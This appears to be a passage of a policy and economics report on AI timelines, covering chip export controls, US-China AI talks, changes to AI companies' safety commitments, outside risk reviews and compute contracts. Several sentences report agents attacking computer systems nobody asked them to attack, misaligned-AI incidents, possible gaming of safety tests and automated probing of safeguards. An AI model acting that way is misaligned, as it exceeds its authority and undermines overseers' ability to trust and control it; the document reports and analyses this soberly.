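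But an early date can also be an argument for slowing down. In the September essay that called for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He added that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. The same forecast can therefore lead rivals to race or to negotiate, depending on whether they fear each other more than the technology.

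### Chip controls as a bet on the date

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. If transformative AI arrives while China still relies on foreign chips, the controls will have protected an American lead when it mattered most. If it arrives later, Ord warned in his essay for Forethought, they may have helped create a stronger competitor. He added that China might also have invaded Taiwan by 2035, cutting the West off from its largest source of chips.

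There is some evidence for both effects. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. But the Chinese chip maker SMIC was producing 7-nanometre processors for Huawei's phones by 2023, despite the restrictions, and in 2024 the Chinese government set up its third and largest national chip fund, worth about $47 billion. It is hard to know how much of this effort the controls caused, because China created the first of these funds in 2014, eight years before the controls began.

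Whether controls are worthwhile can depend on when transformative AI arrives. Suppose they bring a gain of 1 if it arrives before 2033, and a loss of 1 if it arrives later, because China has caught up in chips. They are then worthwhile if an arrival before 2033 is more likely than not. Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 63% chance of arrival during the current and next US presidential terms, which end in January 2033, so the controls would be worthwhile. They would not be under Ord's distribution, which has a median of 2038. If the gain were twice the loss, the controls would be worthwhile if the chance of an early arrival exceeded one third, which might be true under Ord's distribution too.

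The controls also affect whether the two countries can slow down. Amodei argues that democracies can slow AI only by as much as their companies' lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China. On that view, a wider lead in chips gives democracies more time for safety work. Yet restrictions make an agreement with China harder to reach. AI chips and export controls were still in dispute when the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named fresh American curbs on AI chips as a threat to the countries' détente. An American government that expected AI soon would have the strongest reason to keep the controls and the least time to repair the relationship.

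### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. China and the United States agreed to start a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

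In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump listed "super intelligence", farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). The Chinese account in Xiong's article does not mention this agreement.

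None of these measures limits how fast either country develops AI. A channel for incidents could make a race less dangerous by stopping an accident from turning into a crisis. It would do little about hidden capabilities, the main obstacle to pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, unless the two governments also used it to share what their unreleased systems can do. The talks show that rivals can cooperate on some dangers while competing, so Tan's assumption that neither side's restraint can influence the other may be too strong. Testing that assumption properly would require an agreement on speed.

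### Why company leaders say they cannot slow down alone

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (summer 2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies distinguish uncertainty about timelines from rivalry unusually clearly. They write that it is hard to predict how much automating AI research will accelerate progress, and they treat this as a reason to develop ways of slowing down. They say nobody is slowing down already because each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to do so alone.

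Amodei's essay has the same structure. He argues for slowing down because AI is helping to build its successors faster than before, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He wants to limit the slowdown because he fears that China would overtake American companies. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, joined Musk and Altman in supporting the essay, saying it pointed in the right direction.

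David Sacks, a former Trump official, objected that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that he also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they refused, he said, their appeal was either an election-season stunt or an attempt to get rules that suited them. His suspicion is reasonable, because "our rivals would not stop" is a convenient excuse for a company that doesn't want to stop either. But a company could also refuse for an honest reason. In Gan's model, a company that slows down alone gives up some of its chance of winning and removes only a small part of the danger.

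The evidence therefore links racing more closely to rivalry than to uncertainty about dates. Company leaders and the Trump administration say they fear losing to a competitor, and the models produce races even when everyone knows how long the race will last. But public statements may hide other motives, and none of the models compares a known date with an unknown one while keeping the rivalry the same. An uncertain date may still matter when losing would be disastrous, because even a small chance that the rival is nearly finished can justify committing at once.

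If rivalry is the main cause, a more precise forecast would not end the race, and one that gave an early date could intensify it. Competitors would have more reason to slow down if they could see one another's progress, or if they lost less by coming second. Tan suggests sharing the winner's profits and making developers liable for unsafe deployment.

Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators, who would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's and check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to let such evaluators in whether or not its competitors did. Amodei left limits on the speed of development to agreements with other companies and governments, and Anthropic's safety policy also contains provisions about what its competitors do.

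## Do safety promises made years ahead hold? The record of AI companies

A safety promise matters most when the company would rather not keep it, for instance because a rival is catching up. AI companies have tied some promises to dates. Others are if-then commitments, which require a safeguard if a model gains a certain ability. These seem better suited to uncertain timelines, since the company doesn't have to predict when the ability will appear. The best-known example was Anthropic's September 2023 promise to pause if its models became dangerous before its safeguards were ready. Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026.

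### OpenAI's dates

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of keeping superintelligence under human control. It planned to build an AI that could do safety research about as well as a person, then use many copies of it. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date.

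The team lasted ten months, until Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team told Fortune magazine that it never received the promised share.

The deadline was still three years away and the complaints were about resources and priorities, so surprise about timelines does not explain this failure. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If OpenAI's total tripled every year, that amount would be less than 1% of the total three years later.

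In October 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might fail completely. September 2026 has passed, but outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met its first target because Altman named no test that an intern must pass. The term could include an assistant that speeds up OpenAI's researchers, or it might require a system that completes projects alone.

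If the Superalignment team had met its July 2027 deadline, it would have finished its safety work eight months before OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, each setting out the safeguards needed for models with certain dangerous abilities. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause training or delay release if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

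Anthropic hoped its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) would force its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching models, and would encourage competitors to adopt similar rules. Both hopes partly came true. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, eleven other companies have published comparable frameworks, and legislators in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them. Inside Anthropic, the policy helped several departments work together on filters to stop people using its models to make biological weapons.

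Anthropic also revised the policy several times. After the first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted small lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and in one area its tests were not designed to show the safety margin the policy required. In October 2024 it increased the time between full assessments from three months to six. It also replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to argue that each model was still far enough from a dangerous threshold.

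A later revision removed the promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the level below it. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users and that few employees could steal a model. Several of these changes were sensible corrections, but most also made the policy easier to satisfy.

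Anthropic also made it easier to loosen its restrictions in response to competitors. In 2023, it could do so only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could do so if another company had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to act.

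By early 2026, Anthropic was struggling to show that its models were below the next threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It replaced the policy two weeks later.

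### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready in time | Anthropic pauses training or release | No general promise to pause |
| Security strong enough to stop theft by most states | A future requirement for Anthropic | A recommendation to the industry |
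| AI can do an entry-level researcher's work | Anthropic must show that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | Anthropic removed this threshold |
| AI dramatically speeds up AI progress | Anthropic must have stronger safeguards | The industry should make a "strong argument" for safety; Anthropic pursues its own published goals |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required, whatever competitors do |

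The remaining threshold for automated research has been hard to define. In February, it was a model's ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic clarified this definition in April and rewrote it in July. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), AI crosses the threshold if it can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, largely because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

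Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. If an ordinary year multiplies the effective computing power behind AI by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81. AI does not meet the threshold if it only keeps progress steady as other sources of improvement run out, even if progress would be far slower without it. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

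An appendix covers what Anthropic will do about its competitors once a model crosses this threshold. It promises to delay in two situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- **All its competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

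If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Neither promise to delay applies if a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind, or if Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing, which it expects to happen often. Under the old policy, the promise to pause still applied when Anthropic lacked this information. The company now says it may pause even when these exceptions apply and would "strongly consider" doing so, but it doesn't commit to it.

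### The case for withdrawing the promise, and the case against

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023. He argues that the old requirements had begun to distort Anthropic's safety work. Staff knew the company might have to stop if they declared a model over the next threshold, so they were under great pressure to find that it was not. Karnofsky does not think they made unreasonable judgements, but he felt the pressure himself. The policy also steered the security team towards a few measures against model theft, perhaps at the expense of more ordinary improvements. The safeguards for the next level were so far out of reach that they no longer gave staff a useful goal.

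Karnofsky also argues that pausing alone would hurt Anthropic badly and achieve little. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks that if a company paused at a moment like that, outsiders would consider it alarmist and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

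Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic made promises, benefited from them and broke them. He cites Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy, but people who suggested it would do so under pressure were often dismissed. Mowshowitz also points out that the old exception allowed Anthropic to follow a reckless competitor past a threshold, while the new policy allows it to go first.

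That is a strong objection to the claim that little has changed, because using the exception would have required Anthropic to say publicly that AI had become dangerous and to campaign for regulation. Anthropic rewrote the policy before it reached the threshold, so it did not have to do either at that point. Mowshowitz does not think Anthropic should have paused just because it had said it would, and he credits it for announcing the change in advance. He expects the change to hurt future agreements, because companies and governments will have less reason to trust one another's commitments.

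Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three choices: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and later use the exception, or drop it openly and offer something else. They prefer the third because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. But they worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without offering anything in return. They also think Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum number of safety staff, without waiting for its competitors. They add that if only regulation can solve the problem, the company should be lobbying harder for it.

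Dario Amodei defended the change in October as necessary for flexibility. In a reply to a critic, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he listed safety measures that had cost the company money, including a delay in releasing its model Mythos. These examples show that Anthropic will sometimes accept a loss for the sake of safety. But a commitment is meant to let people know what the company will do next year, and the examples are less useful for that.

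### Was it timing or competition?

An if-then commitment contains a hidden forecast. The company does not say when the ability will arrive, but it assumes that the safeguard will be ready first. Otherwise it has to pause, and

length of pause = time to build the safeguard − time until the ability arrives.

Suppose that protecting a model from the most capable states takes five years. A company that has promised this protection can keep its promise without pausing if the dangerous ability is ten years away, but has to stop for three years if it is two years away. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the required security in that time without a pause, possibly of several years, or restrictions with a similar effect.

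Timing therefore made the promise hard to keep, but the difficulty was not a complete surprise. Karnofsky says that even in 2023 he doubted such security was achievable if advanced AI came very soon. He supported the goal because it might prove easier than expected, and because he thought companies would "figure something out" if it did not. The emergency exception shows that Anthropic had also thought about competitors. According to the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, the company misjudged how favourable the environment for policy and coordination would be by 2026.

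Competition probably mattered more than timing. Without rivals, Anthropic would have lost three years of progress and revenue by pausing for that long but could have resumed from the same position, whereas with several rivals close behind, it could have permanently lost its place at the frontier. With a better forecast in 2023, Anthropic would have known that keeping the promise might hurt the company, but a pause would have been no more attractive. Karnofsky opposes committing a company to slow down if its competitors will not, whatever the date.

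The unclear thresholds help explain why Anthropic replaced its policy before declaring that any model had crossed one. Karnofsky began pressing for a new policy in February 2025, a year before it appeared, because he thought the old one was already distorting the company's work. Cost is harder to separate from competition, since a pause is expensive largely because customers can go elsewhere. Most of this evidence also comes from people at Anthropic, for whom fear of reckless competitors is a more flattering motive than fear of lost sales.

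OpenAI's Superalignment promise had a different problem. OpenAI could have supplied the computing power without pausing anything, and no competitor had to act first.

### Exceptions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other leading companies had already made their promises depend on their competitors. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model with "High" ability in an area such as biology. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. But it could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also said it would keep its safeguards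 stronger than the competitor's.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" at which models need more protection. The company wrote that such measures protect society only if all relevant developers take them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same.

OpenAI's promise applied until a competitor went ahead without similar safeguards, so as written it was stricter than Google DeepMind's or Anthropic's new one. In practice, each company decides for itself whether its exception applies, with little reliable information about the others. Outside evaluators could provide some of that information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. If METR repeated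 such studies regularly, a company would find it harder to excuse weak safeguards by guessing that its competitors' were worse.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy partly replaced promises triggered by a model's capabilities with goals that have target dates. Anthropic publishes the goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, reports whether it has met them and sets new ones. The goals are "not hard commitments", but the company says it will try not to lower one merely because it cannot reach it. Karnofsky thinks ambitious but achievable goals motivate staff better than requirements nobody expects to meet.

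The first results appear in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026):

| Goal set in February 2026 | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Study how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; Anthropic set no further goal |
| Begin experimental "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Announced two on 2 April, and later moved one of their deadlines from 15 May to 30 September |
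| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Declared complete on 8 July |
| Check systematically that models follow Claude's published principles | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October, after less extensive testing than planned |
| Find ways around its own safeguards better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |

This is a better record than Superalignment's, and the last result is impressive. In 24 comparisons, Anthropic's automated system beat the best human attempt 23 times and matched it once. The system took one or two days, while the outside testers took weeks or months.

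But Anthropic sets its own goals and judges whether it has met them. It says it "broadly achieved" the postponed security project, a small prototype of an extremely secure research environment. The original goal also included comparable physical security, which Anthropic largely left out in favour of other work, so a stricter reviewer might have called the project a partial success.

The dates also show that some safeguards may arrive late. Anthropic (2026) thinks its AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but its target for a broad improvement in security is 1 July 2027. In May 2026, staff doubted that isolating the company's networks would be feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed", though they have since built prototypes. A gap like this might have forced Anthropic to pause under its old policy,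 but the new one only requires it to explain the gap publicly.

### Can regular reporting replace a binding promise?

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers what the company's models can do, how well its safeguards work and whether the benefits justify the remaining danger. Reports must include models used only inside the company if they pose significantly greater risks than the models already covered. Once Anthropic decides that a new internal model meets this threshold, it has 30 days to publish a separate analysis.

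Outside reviewers have found weaknesses in these reports. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic then planned changes to the public version, according to METR (2026).

The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, raised the rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed that section for METR in October (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently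 ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

This finding makes the reports a weak substitute for a promise. If today's models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, that safety will disappear as models improve, and nobody knows how soon. The reviewers doubted the methods, so the reports might not show when this happens.

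Reviews also take time. The August report described Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and METR's review appeared 14 weeks after that date, in October. The review of the February report came out in May, a month after Anthropic released the more capable Mythos preview. A review every few months can improve the next report, but it often comes too late to influence the release of the models it covers.

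*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR's second review of the August report, shows how much depends on who bears the burden of proof. METR had far more access to internal data for this review, published in November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's estimate of a doubled pace in October is close to the threshold in the current policy, but too uncertain to settle whether Anthropic has crossed it.

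Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, so serious doubt favoured stronger safeguards. ASL-3 came into force because of such doubt. Now AI crosses the threshold for automated research only when Anthropic determines that it has, so the same doubt leaves the company free to continue. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the safety arguments the current policy requires, writing that "They decide what is a good argument."

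Anthropic can also proceed when its report concludes that the danger is high. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make that decision. If their case relies heavily on competitors' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report. Outside review is required only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public report, though the Trust can also request a review.

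Anthropic has gone further than it promised. A Japanese news article by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that on 15 October the company began giving a six-person METR team nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors have, and that it cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues had worked from the internal report alone, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it removed nothing. Under the newer arrangement, evaluators might notice a dangerous change within days, but Anthropic would still decide what to do about it.

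A company could give reports more force by promising a default response to them, such as postponing a release for a month if independent reviewers cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. A month's delay would disrupt the company's plans much less than an open-ended pause, so the company would be more likely to keep the promise. The decision to delay would still depend on the reviewers' judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that nobody has an established method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and that companies may simply have trained their models to do well on the existing tests.

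Cotra also notes that by late September both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, after a series of incidents involving misaligned AI. Companies will therefore sometimes slow down after visible incidents, even while competing, but the 2023 promises were meant to make them slow down before such incidents happened.

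## What does a wrong forecast cost? Buying computing power in advance

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause by publishing a new policy, but it cannot get out of its contracts for computing power, or *compute*, as easily. These contracts oblige it to pay suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, some of it as late as 2045. An AI company can lose money by misjudging AI timelines in either direction. If it buys too much compute, it may be unable to pay, and if it buys too little, its customers may leave for a competitor.

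### Why companies order compute early

A data centre takes one to two years to build. In December 2025, Dario Amodei said that companies already had to decide how much computing power they would need in 2027, according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*. But he did not know whether Anthropic's annual revenue would reach $20 billion or $50 billion in 2026.

Suppliers are also uncertain about future demand. A cloud company has to pay for buildings, electricity and chips before it can rent out computing power, so it often asks for a *take-or-pay* contract, in which the customer promises a minimum payment whether or not it uses the capacity. If Anthropic promised to spend $10 billion but used only $7 billion of compute, it would still owe the other $3 billion.

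Anthropic disclosed its largest contracts of this kind when it prepared to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, lists the terms:

| Supplier | Minimum payment | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 |

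Anthropic can end any of the three contracts if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach. It can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft doesn't deliver. These rights matter because suppliers misjudge dates too. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the capacity it rents from other companies was running late.

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is much easier to leave. According to SpaceX's filing, quoted by Willison (2026), the price is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice. Anthropic would pay about $44 billion over the full term, but it could give notice at any time and owe only about $3.75 billion more. In return, it accepts that SpaceX could withdraw the capacity just as quickly.

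### Amodei's trillion-dollar example

In February 2026, Amodei put the chance of AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" at about 50% within one to three years, and at 90% within ten. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he explained why Anthropic was not buying far more compute to run such AI.

Amodei answered with Anthropic's own growth. Its revenue had risen about tenfold a year, to around $10 billion at the start of 2026. If that continued, annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion a year later. To match it, Anthropic would have to order $1 trillion of compute a year well in advance. Since such contracts run for about five years, the total would be $5 trillion. Small errors in the growth rate would leave it far short:

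| Growth in revenue | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Annual compute bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold each year | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Fivefold each year | $50 billion | $250 billion | $1 trillion |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $10 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |

Amodei said that in either of the last two cases, "you go bankrupt", and that even revenue of $800 billion would not save the company. The $800 billion claim assumes that Anthropic would spend all its expected revenue on compute. But elsewhere in the interview he described a company that earns $150 billion from $100 billion of compute. At that ratio, a company expecting revenue of $1 trillion would buy about $667 billion of compute, and would still make a profit if it earned $800 billion. It would not survive on $250 billion or $100 billion, so his main point holds.

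Patel found this caution hard to square with Amodei's forecasts. Patel said he would be willing to buy $5 trillion of compute to run an actual country of geniuses. If existing companies were slow to hire the geniuses, he argued, the geniuses could start their own companies, or the AI company could have them work on better AI. To Patel, Anthropic seemed to be buying compute as if it expected AI to take another ten years to earn trillions.

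Amodei replied that he was much more confident about when the capability would arrive than about when the revenue would follow. An AI system might invent a cure for a disease, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it approved. Companies also need time for legal checks and security permissions before they can use even a simple coding tool. He thought trillions in revenue might arrive one or two years after the capability, or conceivably five, though he found it hard to see that happening later than 2030.

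A rough calculation shows that both men could be right about the purchases. Suppose a company buys $667 billion of compute for one year. It will earn $1 trillion if growth stays on schedule and $100 billion if growth is a year late. The company gains $333 billion in the first case and loses $567 billion in the second, so the purchase is profitable on average only if growth has more than a 63% chance of staying on schedule. Someone who put that chance at 50% would decline, as would someone who put it at 5%. Anthropic's caution therefore fits longer timelines, as Patel said, but it also fits Amodei's. Outsiders cannot learn much about a company's timelines from its refusal to bet everything on one year.

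Patel also argued that a larger purchase becomes worthwhile if a competitor is making one. Amodei agreed there would be some gain, but thought the competitor might go bankrupt first.

### The newsvendor rule

Economists call this kind of decision the *newsvendor problem*. A newspaper seller has to order papers before knowing how many people will want one. Each paper too few costs the seller the profit on a sale, and each paper too many costs whatever the seller paid for it. To earn the most on average, the seller should order up to the level of demand at which

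probability that demand is no higher = shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + surplus cost).

Amodei's stylised figures give both costs. $50 billion of compute used to serve customers supports $150 billion of revenue, so each $1 of compute brings in $3. A company that is $1 short of compute misses out on $2 of profit, while a company with $1 too much wastes that $1. The rule gives 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or 67%, so the company should aim for the 67th percentile of demand, which means having enough compute in about two out of three possible futures.

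Suppose that demand for compute is equally likely to be 50, 100, 200 or 400. There is a 50% chance that demand will be no higher than 100 and a 75% chance that it will be no higher than 200, so the rule recommends buying 200. The table gives the profit in each case:

| Compute bought | Demand 50 | Demand 100 | Demand 200 | Demand 400 | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 162.5 |
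| 150 | 0 | 150 | 300 | 300 | 187.5 |
| 200 | −50 | 100 | 400 | 400 | 212.5 |
| 400 | −250 | −100 | 200 | 800 | 162.5 |

A company that knew demand in advance would buy exactly that amount and earn 375 on average. Without that knowledge, it would earn only 212.5 on average even if it followed the best rule, so uncertainty costs it more than two-fifths of its possible profit.

Buying 200 has the highest average profit but loses 50 when demand is lowest. A company that could not survive that loss might prefer to buy 150, which earns 25 less on average but never loses money. Buying 150 is the better choice if bankruptcy would wipe out more than 100 in future profit, because a 25% chance of losing 100 costs 25 on average.

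Anthropic's approach is closer to the safer purchase. Amodei said in 2025 that the company wanted to be confident it could pay for its compute even in a "10th percentile" scenario, where only one future in ten would be worse, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk*. The company could still buy more compute than it would need in that scenario. In the example, 10th-percentile demand is 50 units, which would bring in revenue of 150, enough to buy 150 units. Amodei's rule limits the risk of bankruptcy, whereas the newsvendor rule maximises average profit.

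Under both rules, a lower profit margin means buying less compute. If competition forced prices down until each 1 spent on compute brought in only 2, the newsvendor target would fall from the 67th to the 50th percentile, and the most the company could safely buy would fall from 150 to 100. Savings raise the safe limit. At the original prices, a company with 50 in the bank could buy 200 and survive the worst case.

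The 67th-percentile target also depends on what the calculation leaves out. Amodei assumed that an AI company spends as much on training new models as on serving customers. If the company has to buy 2 of compute for every 3 of revenue, a shortage costs 1 and a surplus costs 2, and the target falls to the 33rd percentile. But researchers can use spare compute, so a surplus still has some value. Customers who cannot get service may also leave for good. If each unit of unmet demand in the original example cost a further 2 in future profit, the target would rise to the 80th percentile and the company should buy 400. Two well-run companies with the same forecast could therefore place very different orders.

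### Anthropic bought too little

Anthropic's first large error was underestimating demand. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that the popularity of Anthropic's coding and office tools surprised the company in 2026, and it had to look urgently for more compute. Annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). In the third quarter Anthropic earned $17 billion, or $68 billion annualised, well above the top of the range Amodei had given in December.

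To keep up, the company bought compute at short notice, which it wrote in its filing "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its spending on compute and infrastructure rose by 77% in one quarter, while revenue rose by 47%, and an operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly blamed the short-term compute, but it would have made a profit without the $2 billion of charges for matching its employees' charitable donations.

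Amodei had told Patel that AI companies profit when they underestimate demand and lose money when they overestimate it. He assumed that a company short of computing power would take some from research to sell to customers. Anthropic could instead buy more at a higher price, so its underestimate reduced its profit.

Being able to buy late also changes the newsvendor calculation. If a company can always buy emergency compute at 2 a unit instead of 1, each unit it is short costs it only an extra 1. In the earlier example, ordering 100 in advance and ordering 200 then give the same average profit, 262.5, but ordering 100 never makes a loss. The company pays the higher price in order to decide later, which is another example of the value of waiting. But if demand rises unexpectedly across the whole industry at once, there may be no emergency compute to buy at any price.

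The third quarter also showed how close Amodei's bad scenario was. Revenue had grown by 144% in the second quarter, much faster than the 78% a quarter needed for tenfold annual growth. In the third quarter it grew by 47%, which would multiply revenue by about 4.6 in a year if it continued. A company that had ordered compute for tenfold growth based on the second quarter would have begun to look overcommitted by the third. However, one slow quarter does not establish a trend, and revenue was still twelve times what it had been a year earlier.

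### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic has since committed to far more compute. The amended filing of 2 November lists $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). About half is due by the end of 2030 and the rest between 2031 and 2045.

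Anthropic's next payments look manageable. It owes $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace, and it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. After that, commitments average about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030. Revenue would have to grow by about 70% to equal that amount, and roughly triple to keep compute spending at 58% of revenue, its third-quarter share. Anthropic could reach either level without transformative AI or the trillion-dollar growth that Amodei described. But it will need to buy more compute than these contracts provide if it wants to keep growing.

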